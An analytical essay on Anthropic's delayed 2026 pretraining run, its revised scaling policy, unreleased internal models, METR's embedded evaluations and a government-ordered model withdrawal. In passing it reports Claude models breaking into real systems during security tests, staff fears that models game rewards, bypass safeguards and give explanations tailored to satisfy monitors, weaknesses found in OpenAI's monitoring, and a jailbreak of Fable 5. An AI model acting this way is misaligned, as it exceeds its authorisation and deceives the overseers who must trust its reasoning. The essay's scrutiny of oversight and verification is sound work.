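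## Anthropic's delayed training run and the problem of checking it

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic said that it had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January to improve security and safety first. Nine months earlier it had dropped a written promise to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind. Nobody outside the company had seen the original schedule, and there was no model to test, as with OpenAI's paused runs. But Anthropic had also disclosed a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement can lead to lawsuits.

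### The promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outran its ability to follow its own safety rules (quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). That version already included an exception. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI, that it let Anthropic loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version widened the exception so that Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach a dangerous level of ability without equivalent protections.

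Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, turned the exception into the normal case.

| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic promises to delay | Whenever its safeguards fall short of what a model's abilities require | When it has a clear lead, or when all its close rivals can show that they have contained catastrophic risk and it has not yet matched them |
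| Which models this covers | Any that reach a capability threshold | Only "highly capable" ones, for example a model that could fit two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| If a rival is less careful | Anthropic may lower its safeguards | Anthropic makes no promise to delay |

Suppose Anthropic is about to finish a highly capable model without adequate safeguards, and a careless rival is a month behind. The 2023 policy would have required Anthropic to stop unless it could call the situation an extreme emergency. Under version 3.0 it can continue, because it has no clear lead and its rival is not safe, so neither condition applies. It does promise to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do. By July Anthropic had revised the policy four more times, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still has an appendix of commitments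 that depend on competitors.

### Could a lone pause make things worse?

Anthropic's main argument for the change is that a pause by one company may leave the world less safe. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research.

Anthropic (2026) gave two further reasons in its announcement. First, it had found that models could approach a capability threshold without anyone being sure they had crossed it. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Second, it said that a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements.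 The research institute RAND describes the highest of its five security levels for model weights, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

Williams and Freund add that if crossing a threshold triggers a ruinous pause, a company has an incentive to decide that it hasn't crossed it, and the public then gets a misleading picture of the risk.

The main argument against pausing depends on Anthropic being safer than whoever would overtake it, and every developer can believe that of itself. The argument is also weaker against short pauses than long ones, because a company that is three months ahead can stop for six weeks and still be ahead. Carlsmith calls this burning a lead.

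Critics mostly objected to how Anthropic had presented the old promise. thezvi thought it better to drop the promise openly than to break it later, but argued that people had relied on it. He reprints an exchange in which an Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, rebuked a sceptic for doubting that the policy said when the company would pause. Oliver Habryka, a longtime critic of the company, said that its employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. He agreed with abandoning the old policy, which he considered unworkable, but thought Anthropic should still face consequences for breaking its word.

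Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, replied in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. He conceded that readers could easily have thought the company was "binding ourselves to the mast".

Williams and Freund regretted losing the signal that a pause would have sent. Stopping work on its main product shows governments that a company takes the danger seriously, and they probably won't react the same way if it publishes a report calling the risk unacceptable and then goes ahead. On balance, Williams and Freund came to accept the new policy, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. thezvi also doubted that it would, but promised to publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost.

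### What Anthropic stopped or delayed

Anthropic disclosed one group of pauses on 1 September and another on 30 November.

| Disclosed | What Anthropic stopped or delayed | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Hacking tests of unreleased models by outside partners, and its own for a shorter time | Unstated |
| 1 September | RL on unreleased models in higher-risk environments | Several weeks, and longer for some environments |
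| 1 September | New features from some product teams | Until the reassigned staff met set security goals |
| 30 November | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks |
| 30 November | General release of new frontier models | Until classifiers against misuse improve |
| 30 November | Use of each new frontier model for research on more capable ones | 14 days after training |

The September pauses of tests and RL followed a series of incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. An RL environment is a simulated setting where a model practises tasks, and a badly built one can reward the model for cheating or give it access to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that Anthropic added live monitoring and strengthened the barriers around these environments during the pauses, and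 had restarted most of them by 1 September. Like OpenAI's two-week pause after the Hugging Face break-in, this was repair work that almost any company would have had to do.

The staff moves are harder to explain as damage control. Anthropic reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and gave some pretraining researchers security work too. The engineers' moves began in April, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), months before Anthropic disclosed any incidents. These engineers make up just under 3% of the roughly 5,300 people it employed at the end of September. Taking engineers off products is a sacrifice for a company, though customers also pay for security and reliability.

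Anthropic presented the November steps as a choice. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes Amodei as saying the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" and that no specific incident prompted the delay. Staff would use the time to work on security and alignment (making a model's behaviour fit human values and intentions). Scripps News reports that Anthropic was also setting up new computing systems that would make the model's weights harder to steal. Amodei said the delay would continue if he was not satisfied by January.

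Much of Anthropic's work continued, because the delay applied only to the first stage of training for one model. The company could still do smaller-scale research, run RL on existing models and serve customers. It released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The hold on general release must therefore concern newer models, which Anthropic can still use in-house. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable" and argued for slowing down instead.

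### The 14-day rule

The 14-day rule applies to any newly trained model that advances the frontier. For two weeks, staff may use the model for alignment, security and other safety work, but not for research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei describes the rule as an experiment.

The aim is to catch a model's faults before it helps build its successors. According to Anthropic's prospectus, as reported by CBS News, models that help build other models could pass on flaws that are hard to detect, and new models could arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate them. Two weeks is much longer than the 24 hours Anthropic spent in February reviewing Claude Mythos Preview before letting staff use it widely.

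The rule probably slows Anthropic's research only a little. If Anthropic trained a frontier model every ten weeks and each one made its researchers 10% more productive than the last (both figures are invented), the rule would delay each 10% gain by two weeks out of ten, reducing research output by about 2%. The loss would be larger if each model were a bigger improvement, but two weeks of testing would also be most useful then.

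Enforcing the rule depends on separating safety research from capability research, but some work is both. An engineer who uses the new model to find mistakes in training data may make the next model both safer and more capable. Anthropic decides how to classify such work. Tech Trenches observes that Amodei's essay mentions an evaluator who could judge this, but that it names nobody to check the 14 days or to record which jobs used the new model.

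### Reading the prospectus against the essay

In June the blogger itbb asked in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* whether anyone would notice if a listed AI company slowed development of its next model. itbb thought this question mattered more than whether Anthropic was being hypocritical. By late November outsiders had four sources of evidence: the prospectus, the essay, the company's releases and its share price.

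Anthropic's prospectus, made public on 26 October, mentioned the delay among its risk factors. According to Tech Trenches' quotations from it, Anthropic had "recently" decided to delay pretraining its new base model "for more than a month". A base model is the product of pretraining, which the developer trains further to make products. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that the stated purpose was to protect the weights and other intellectual property from theft, and that Anthropic warned such pauses could postpone revenue and leave it behind competitors.

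NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* describes a delayed start, although its headline, like some other coverage, suggests that the run stopped partway. The difference affects how to read "more than a month". If the run was originally due in November, it could not have been late on 26 October, so the phrase must mean the planned length of the delay. Alternatively, the filing may refer to an earlier postponement, with November already a revised date. Tech Trenches assumes that the filing and the essay describe the same delay, which is likely but unproven.

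Amodei's dates also leave the length of the delay unclear. Moving the run from some day in November to some day in January, at least six weeks later, could delay it by anywhere from 6 to 13 weeks. If the delay is exactly six weeks, the original date fell between 20 and 30 November. In that case, the run was at most ten days late when Amodei published his essay, and he was mostly announcing what Anthropic intended to do.

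The two documents also give different reasons. The prospectus, as reported, mentions theft, while the essay mentions both theft and alignment. Theft is a safety problem, but even a company that cared only about money would want to prevent it.

### What the legal risk does and does not rule out

US investors can sue a company over a materially false prospectus without proving that it meant to deceive them. That makes the prospectus better evidence than the essay, though a listed company can face lawsuits over its chief executive's essays too.

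However, legal risk is only weak evidence that the delay was real, because it does little to deter this kind of lie. If Anthropic had invented the delay, investors would have thought its next model was further off than it was. They would have been pleased to learn the truth and would probably not have sued.

The prospectus is more useful as evidence about the reason for the delay. If the run was late because an early experiment had failed or the chips had not arrived, but Anthropic told investors that it was improving security, shareholders who later lost money could argue that the company had hidden the real reason from them. The prospectus therefore gives some grounds for thinking that technical problems did not cause the delay, whereas Meta repeatedly postponed Llama 4 Behemoth, reportedly because of weak results.

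Waiting for chips is the most plausible rival explanation for the delay. Anthropic did not expect to have all the computing power it was renting from SpaceX until December, so a large run that began in January could use capacity that a November run could not. Both explanations can be partly true, since the new security measures include new computing systems, which take time to install regardless of their purpose.

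The prospectus gives some support to the view that Anthropic gave something up by delaying. As thezvi reads it, the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed. A later base model and a 14-day wait both hinder that plan, if only slightly. The commitments also went further than Anthropic's earlier position. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, the company was still saying in June that it would pause only if competitors verifiably did the same.

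### Releases and the share price

Outsiders can see Anthropic's recent releases but can't learn much about the delay from them. A company can keep improving products built on an existing base model for months, so a late pretraining run doesn't affect what customers can buy until much later. Even then, products may be late by less than six weeks, because researchers can use the wait to find better training methods.

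Later releases could offer a partial check. Pretraining at this scale takes weeks or months, and further training and testing follow. If a model built on the new base were released in February, a January start would be hard to believe. A model that knew a lot about events in December 2026 would be consistent with a January start, though developers can also add recent text later in training.

Anthropic's shares rose by $14.57, or 15.9%, to $106.45 on the day of the essay. The rise is almost no evidence that investors liked the delay or thought it harmless. The prospectus had disclosed a delay before the shares ever traded, so the price already reflected much of the news. The index company MSCI was also adding Anthropic to its indexes at the close that day, which forced funds that track them to buy. Tech Trenches, which reports this, puts the rise on the morning of the announcement at about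 7% and says it can't tell how much of that rise the essay caused.

### What would count as proof

Somebody who wanted to verify the delay would have to establish several separate facts, and no single record covers them all.

| Fact to establish | Record that would help | How it could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic meant to start in November | A dated plan lodged with an outsider beforehand | The company could lodge an early date that it never expected to meet |
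| It didn't start until January | Computing logs, compared with the cloud providers' own records | Busy chips may be doing other work, and smaller runs could do part of the job |
| It could have started in November | Delivery dates for chips, and records of when the data and code were ready | Being ready is partly a matter of opinion |
| Safety work ended the delay | Written conditions for restarting, and the dates on which the work met them | The conditions could be easy |

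For the first of these, Anthropic could publish a hash of its training schedule so that it could later show the document had not changed, as it did with its write-ups of unpatched software flaws. But a hash is weaker evidence for a plan than for a software flaw, because a company could publish hashes of several schedules, one for November and one for January, and later reveal whichever made it look more careful. Giving the plan to a third party would prevent this, as long as the third party knew there was only one plan.

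An outsider could tell whether a company really planned to train a model on the date it had lodged by looking for spending that made sense only if it did. A company that intends to train a huge model in November will have reserved chips and assigned staff by October.

The computing logs may already exist. In its February policy, Anthropic said it would centralise the logs of "all critical AI-development activities" and have AI search them for security threats and other problems. Anthropic controls those logs, so an auditor would want to compare them with records the company doesn't control. Amazon and Google rent computing power to Anthropic and keep their own records, in which a large pretraining run should be visible because it occupies many chips for weeks. Both companies own Anthropic shares, so they are not disinterested, but to mislead an auditor they would have to falsify their own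 records.

The policy also provides for a third party to review, about once a year, whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The delay was a voluntary step outside the policy, so the reviewer could find Anthropic fully compliant without examining the delay. The evaluators Anthropic has begun admitting to its offices could check more if their agreements covered training schedules.

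The easiest improvement would be to publish conditions for restarting the pretraining run. Anthropic set security goals for the teams it reassigned and did not let them return to their old jobs until they had met those goals. It could publish similar goals for the run, leaving out details that would help a thief. It could also update its published figure for the share of its AI research computing power that goes to safety, which Wang and Soni report was about 6% in a sample week in July. If the company is using the delay for safety work, that share should be higher in December.

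Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Nolan after the September disclosures that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions to slow down. Predictability helps with verification, because an auditor can check a company's conduct against a rule much more easily than against a plan that only the company has seen.

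### Safety news and the share sale

Tech Trenches also charges that Anthropic repeatedly issues warnings close to a product launch or a financing event. The company filed confidentially to sell shares on 1 June and published a report on slowing AI development on 4 June. Amodei published his first essay on pacing on 12 September, ten days before the release of Opus 5.5, and his second on 30 November, eleven days after the shares began trading in an $81 billion offering, the largest on record. Another example, which Tech Trenches does not mention, is that Anthropic disclosed its first pauses on 1 September, the day it released Fable 5.1.

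The blog says it cannot prove that anyone planned this, and the pattern is less striking than it looks because Anthropic had so much news. About 61% of the days from June to November fall within eleven days of at least one of seven events: the confidential filing, the releases of Fable 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, the public prospectus, and the first day of trading. Four random dates from that period would all fall that close to an event about 14% of the time. The figure would probably be higher after including other launches, such as Opus 5, and accounting for critics choosing what counts as close after seeing the dates.

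The order of events doesn't fit the charge very well either. If Anthropic had wanted the delay to help sell its shares, it could have announced the delay prominently before the sale. Instead, it listed the delay as a risk that might cost investors money, and published the essay after collecting the $81 billion. It may still have gained from the publicity, since its founders and employees own shares and it wants Congress to require other leading developers to wait too.

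Anthropic described the delay to investors as a risk and to everyone else as an act of leadership. Tech Trenches treats this difference as a reason for suspicion, but the delay is easier to believe because Anthropic told both audiences about it.

### Did safety decide it?

Anthropic had not trained the model it put off in November, so no one had the capability, including Anthropic. Anthropic has the models on hold and the public doesn't, but no outsider has published tests that show what they can do. The 14-day rule is unusual because it withholds access from Anthropic's own researchers. In most of the other cases, the company restricted its customers and kept the full model for itself.

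Anthropic would very probably have started the run sooner if it had not been concerned about security and alignment, though perhaps only a few weeks sooner if it was also waiting for chips. It had plenty of money, and it had told investors that falling behind would hurt the business.

Safety was probably the deciding reason for the delay, if safety includes protecting the weights from theft. This conclusion is less certain than the one about Claude Mythos Preview, because outsiders could test that model and compare what different customers received. For the pretraining run, outsiders have only a few words in a prospectus, an essay and a start date they cannot confirm. Anthropic's actions in January will provide more evidence. If it postpones the run again because it has missed a published safety goal, a chip shortage will be a much less convincing explanation.

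## Models kept for internal use, and the outside evaluators who see them

By November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were both using models stronger than any they sold. Some of these were research versions that Anthropic says it never planned to release. The companies may be holding others back until they have better safeguards. Customers can't test either kind, so outsiders must rely on the companies' documents, employees who spoke to reporters anonymously, and a few independent assessors to whom the companies have begun giving access.

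### Model 2 and its successors

On 14 August Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models as of 15 July. thezvi's review, *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes two unreleased models covered in the report. Model 1 was about as capable as Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic expected to use it little, even internally. Model 2 was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff used Model 2 "heavily" for coding, data generation and work by AI agents.

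The size of Model 2's lead depends on the test. On Anthropic's capability index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. That test may be a poor guide to general ability, since the older Mythos Preview also beat Mythos 5 on it, with 54.8%.

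Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them. If so, Anthropic had no planned release to cancel over safety concerns. OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an AI-written summary in a database of AI incidents, instead gives fears about misalignment and hacking as the reason for not releasing the model. thezvi thought the model might be specialised for internal work, too dangerous to release, or too useful to rivals.

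Anthropic's own explanation is the most believable, because the company could easily have claimed credit for slowing Model 2 for safety, as OpenAI had done with Astra a week earlier. Instead, Anthropic said that its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in its report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Its use of Model 2 to generate data also resembles its reported use of Claude 3.5 Opus, which it never sold.

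The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic went on to finish training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. Anthropic uses these names with outsiders and different ones internally. None of the three had been released as of 5 November. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out four days later, so one of the three may since have been released under another name.

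Anyone who looks only at public models can misjudge how fast AI is improving. When Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5, it estimated that its models were improving 1.7 times as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated 1.9 times after adding newer unreleased models.

### Proofs by models that nobody can buy

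In November an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. An unreleased OpenAI model helped prove hundreds of other results.

Proofs are unusually good evidence that a capability exists, because mathematicians can check them without access to the model. They are weaker evidence that the public lacks it. A proof doesn't show how much the mathematician contributed, how many attempts failed or how much computing the model used. In thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford guesses that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing as ordinary users do. Part of the gap between internal and public results may therefore come from this difference in computing. Measuring that part would require giving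 a public model the same problems, tools and computing.

### What employees told Axios

On 24 November Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted their companies could safely release their strongest models. It cited more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises the two main worries. One is that reinforcement learning can teach a model to game its rewards and bypass its safeguards. The other is that models increasingly hide their reasoning, and the most advanced ones sometimes give explanations meant to satisfy the people monitoring them.

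Some sources thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models internal or offer them only through products for business, science and mathematics, according to Business Today's *Stop training new models*.

The article mixed claims that outsiders can check with others that they can't.

| Claim | Who makes it | What outsiders can check |
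|---|---|---|
| Model 2 is stronger than Mythos 5 | Anthropic, in its August report | METR has seen internal test scores |
| Anthropic had finished two more models by October | METR, from Anthropic's data | METR's word |
| Unreleased models can help prove major theorems | The companies | The proofs, but not how the models found them |
| Testers have at times been unable to control internal models | Unnamed sources | Only the break-ins that the companies have admitted |
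| Many employees doubt that the strongest models are safe to release | Unnamed sources | Nothing so far |

Two dozen sources are enough to show that there is a debate, but not how many of their colleagues agree with them. Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees, so 24 sources would be less than half a percent of its staff even if they all worked there. Worried employees are also more likely than others to contact a reporter, but any who owned Anthropic shares had a reason to keep quiet, since the shares had started trading only five days earlier.

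Anthropic's August report sounds much calmer. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low", though this was up from "very low" in February. Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after its models broke into real systems during security tests. It was also less sure of its assessment of Model 2 than of earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. The report doesn't necessarily contradict the Axios sources, since it covered events only up to 15 July, before Anthropic had finished Models 3 and 4.

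Neither company disputed the main point in its reply to Axios. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Some employees feared that executives would put profit first. If those employees are right, the staff's doubts are poor evidence of why any particular model is still unreleased, because executives make that decision.

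### What in-house use protects against

Keeping a dangerous model internal protects it from criminals, but the company's own researchers can still use it to build stronger ones. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* calls today's best model "the key tool for building tomorrow's" and gives three reasons a company might deny it to others:

- It doesn't want competitors to catch up.
- It doesn't want foreign adversaries to benefit, which was Anthropic's stated reason for restricting access in June.
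- It wants a lead big enough to let it pause later and spend the time on safety.

The third reason would make today's secrecy a preparation for what Carlsmith calls burning a lead. It is also convenient for companies, because one that only wants to win would act the same way until it was time to pause. In the 2026 interview study, half of those who took a clear position expected companies to reserve models that speed up AI research for internal use. Anthropic's 14-day rule gives up a little of the head start that such a model provides.

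Keeping a model secret also doesn't prevent harm that the model causes by itself. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before release, and one of the OpenAI models involved in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was indeed unreleased. Anthropic likewise told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

Internal users may also get a less protected model than customers do. *AI Behind Closed Doors* speculated about this in 2025, and Anthropic has since disclosed an example. Its contractors used models with the bioweapon filters off for eleven months, in 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Most of those exchanges probably had nothing to do with biology. Still, a model that many contractors can use is less contained than "internal" suggests, because contractors are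 not employees.

Fewer people look for faults in an internal model than in a released one. Customers complained about Fable 5's limits within days, and Anthropic changed one of them almost at once. An internal model has no customers, and California's disclosure law requires a public report only when a developer releases a model. Even Congress has trouble getting answers. Anthropic told Representative Greg Casar of Texas that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs after its models' break-ins. In a follow-up letter, Casar's office complained that the company had not fully explained which models and dates the review covered, or whether it could affirm that the three incidents it had reported were the only ones.

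### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Outside testing has traditionally depended on releases. OpenAI has let independent groups test early versions of its models before launch since GPT-4, but a model with no launch date can miss such tests. METR therefore began assessing whole companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the models' unedited written reasoning. The companies decided which non-public information METR could publish.

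METR then went much further at Anthropic, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working there from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

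METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It published its answer on 5 November.

| Anthropic's rate of improvement | Multiple of the earlier rate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2 | 1.3 to 3 |
| Anthropic's capability index since October 2025 | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same index, analysed in other ways | | 1.1 to 2.9 |
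| With models from all developers included | 1.4 | |

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If the rate has doubled and that guess is right, Anthropic would be improving its models at 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. The estimated acceleration could be too high, because the index measures tasks that are easy to check and because progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

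In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model gave a much larger figure, saying it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, since people had answered quickly and a faster engineer doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. An engineer who writes code in a twelfth of the time may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly says that an eightfold rise in the code each engineer produces almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

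METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In the public version of the August report, Anthropic said AI was making research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the company had exceeded two. One of Anthropic's own indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

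The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny, but it matters under Anthropic's policy. The policy's promises to delay cover only "highly capable" models, and its example of what makes a model highly capable is doubling the 2018–2024 pace of progress. METR used a later baseline, so its doubling isn't quite the same measurement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the November report but spoke for herself, thought Anthropic appeared to have passed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" by then.

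METR (2026) had found a smaller problem in the previous risk report, from February, in which Anthropic counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". Outsiders who saw only the published summary could not have found this miscount. METR also objected that the report's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

### What the evaluators could publish

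METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic cut it heavily. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which ones depended on the removed material.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. In a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. Both reasons are plausible, and either would lead Anthropic to cut the same passages.

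Readers therefore have to trust METR on much of this. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that there was some disagreement within METR's team and that donations fund the organisation. METR was willing to question Anthropic's position on the threshold, which is a good sign of its independence. The headline figure is a less certain sign, because investors about to buy Anthropic's shares could take a doubling of progress as good news.

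The August visit was separate from the embedded evaluator programme that Amodei promised in September as part of slowing AI development. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that this programme began in October on better terms. Six METR researchers got offices, company laptops and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams. METR is the only evaluator at the highest of three levels. Evaluators at the middle level see less but can publish without approval, while those at the lowest do narrow reviews and need permission to publish.

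OpenAI started with a more restrictive trial. Soni and Mehraj report in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one person for three weeks. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. In mid-November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with four assessors: METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining models; and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally.

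| Arrangement (2026) | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, August to October | Wide internal data and about 15 interviews | Anthropic could remove anything non-public, and METR could disclose that it had |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Six people with nearly an employee's access | Anthropic can't block a report and can ask for cuts only in narrow categories, which METR may describe and dispute |
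| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August | Code, documents and some staff, with an escort on site | A broad public summary only, and the evaluators could not independently disclose OpenAI's cuts |
| Four assessors at OpenAI, from November | An agreed scope for each | They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays |

Anthropic's new terms might not have protected the evidence that METR lost in November. Anthropic can still remove material such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's architecture. Figures on how efficiently it trains models could be a borderline case of architectural detail, and it won't be clear how narrow that category is until the first serious disagreement.

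Companies have some reason to be careful about outside evaluators. They worry that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals, and METR now works inside competing companies. METR also reported two security incidents in August, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

Anthropic compared its programme to the examiners that regulators place in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that banks get whole teams of examiners, and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Six people is about one for every 880 Anthropic employees. Bank examiners also work for an authority that can give the bank orders, whereas METR can publish a warning but nothing in the reported terms lets it stop a release or a training run.

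Outside reviewers and lawmakers could read material that the public can't. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, can ask for an outside review of the risk reports, but it had not done so for the August report. thezvi suggests that Congress subpoena METR's full report, which would let lawmakers check the conclusions without revealing the details to competitors.

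### What embedded evaluators can answer

Embedded evaluators are very well placed to establish whether a capability exists. METR saw unreleased models' scores, examples of the tasks and the cost of the models' runs. An evaluator with the same information about the November proofs could tell whether they came from a better model or a bigger budget.

Outside evaluators can also find out who is denied the capability. They could check access records to see which employees and contractors use a model, and with which safeguards switched on, then compare the internal version with the one customers get.

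It is harder to tell whether a company would otherwise have released the model, but internal plans would help. If Model 2 was only an experiment, an evaluator should find no price for it, no product name and no chips set aside to serve customers. METR had a different assignment, and the published summary of its data mentions no launch plans. The agreed scope at OpenAI matters because an evaluator has to be allowed to look for such plans.

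A company's deciding reason for withholding a model is the hardest thing for an evaluator to establish. Executives may have several reasons and write down only the most respectable one. Lawyers are also likely to be involved in any decision to withhold a dangerous model, and Anthropic can remove privileged legal advice from METR's reports. Evaluators would learn more by asking the company, when it finishes a model, whether it plans to sell the model and what safety conditions would have to be met first. If the company then met those conditions and still kept the model to itself, the evaluators would have good reason to look for another motive.

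## Releases stopped or limited by the US government

A company may also hold back a model because the government orders or asks it to. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same model with different safeguards, off the market for 19 days. The same month, the government asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. Neither company wanted these limits, so neither was showing restraint. But once officials have a say in who gets a model, it is harder to tell whether a company chose later limits itself.

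### The June executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The order gave federal agencies 60 days to create a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

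The order also called for a voluntary framework under which a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. In the order's text, this period comes before the developer gives the model to the trusted partners, so the public could wait longer than 30 days. News reports usually describe it as the 30 days before release.

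The order states that it does not authorise a mandatory licensing scheme. Just Security points out that the administration could not lawfully have created one without a new law or an existing legal power, and the order cites none. Ten days later, the Commerce Department found a legal power it could use against one company.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, three days after releasing the two models, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

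The letter cited national security but gave no details. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a jailbreak, a way past Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the government's version of events, as given by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that the jailbreak could help make a cyberweapon work, and that the administration had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, but Anthropic refused. Anthropic's statement doesn't mention such a request. It described the jailbreak as narrow and said it had turned up only a few minor flaws that were already known.

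Anthropic's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), was slightly less favourable to the company. It acknowledged that the model had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws. Anthropic then gave the same task to eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could do it. If those results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, though Anthropic ran the tests itself.

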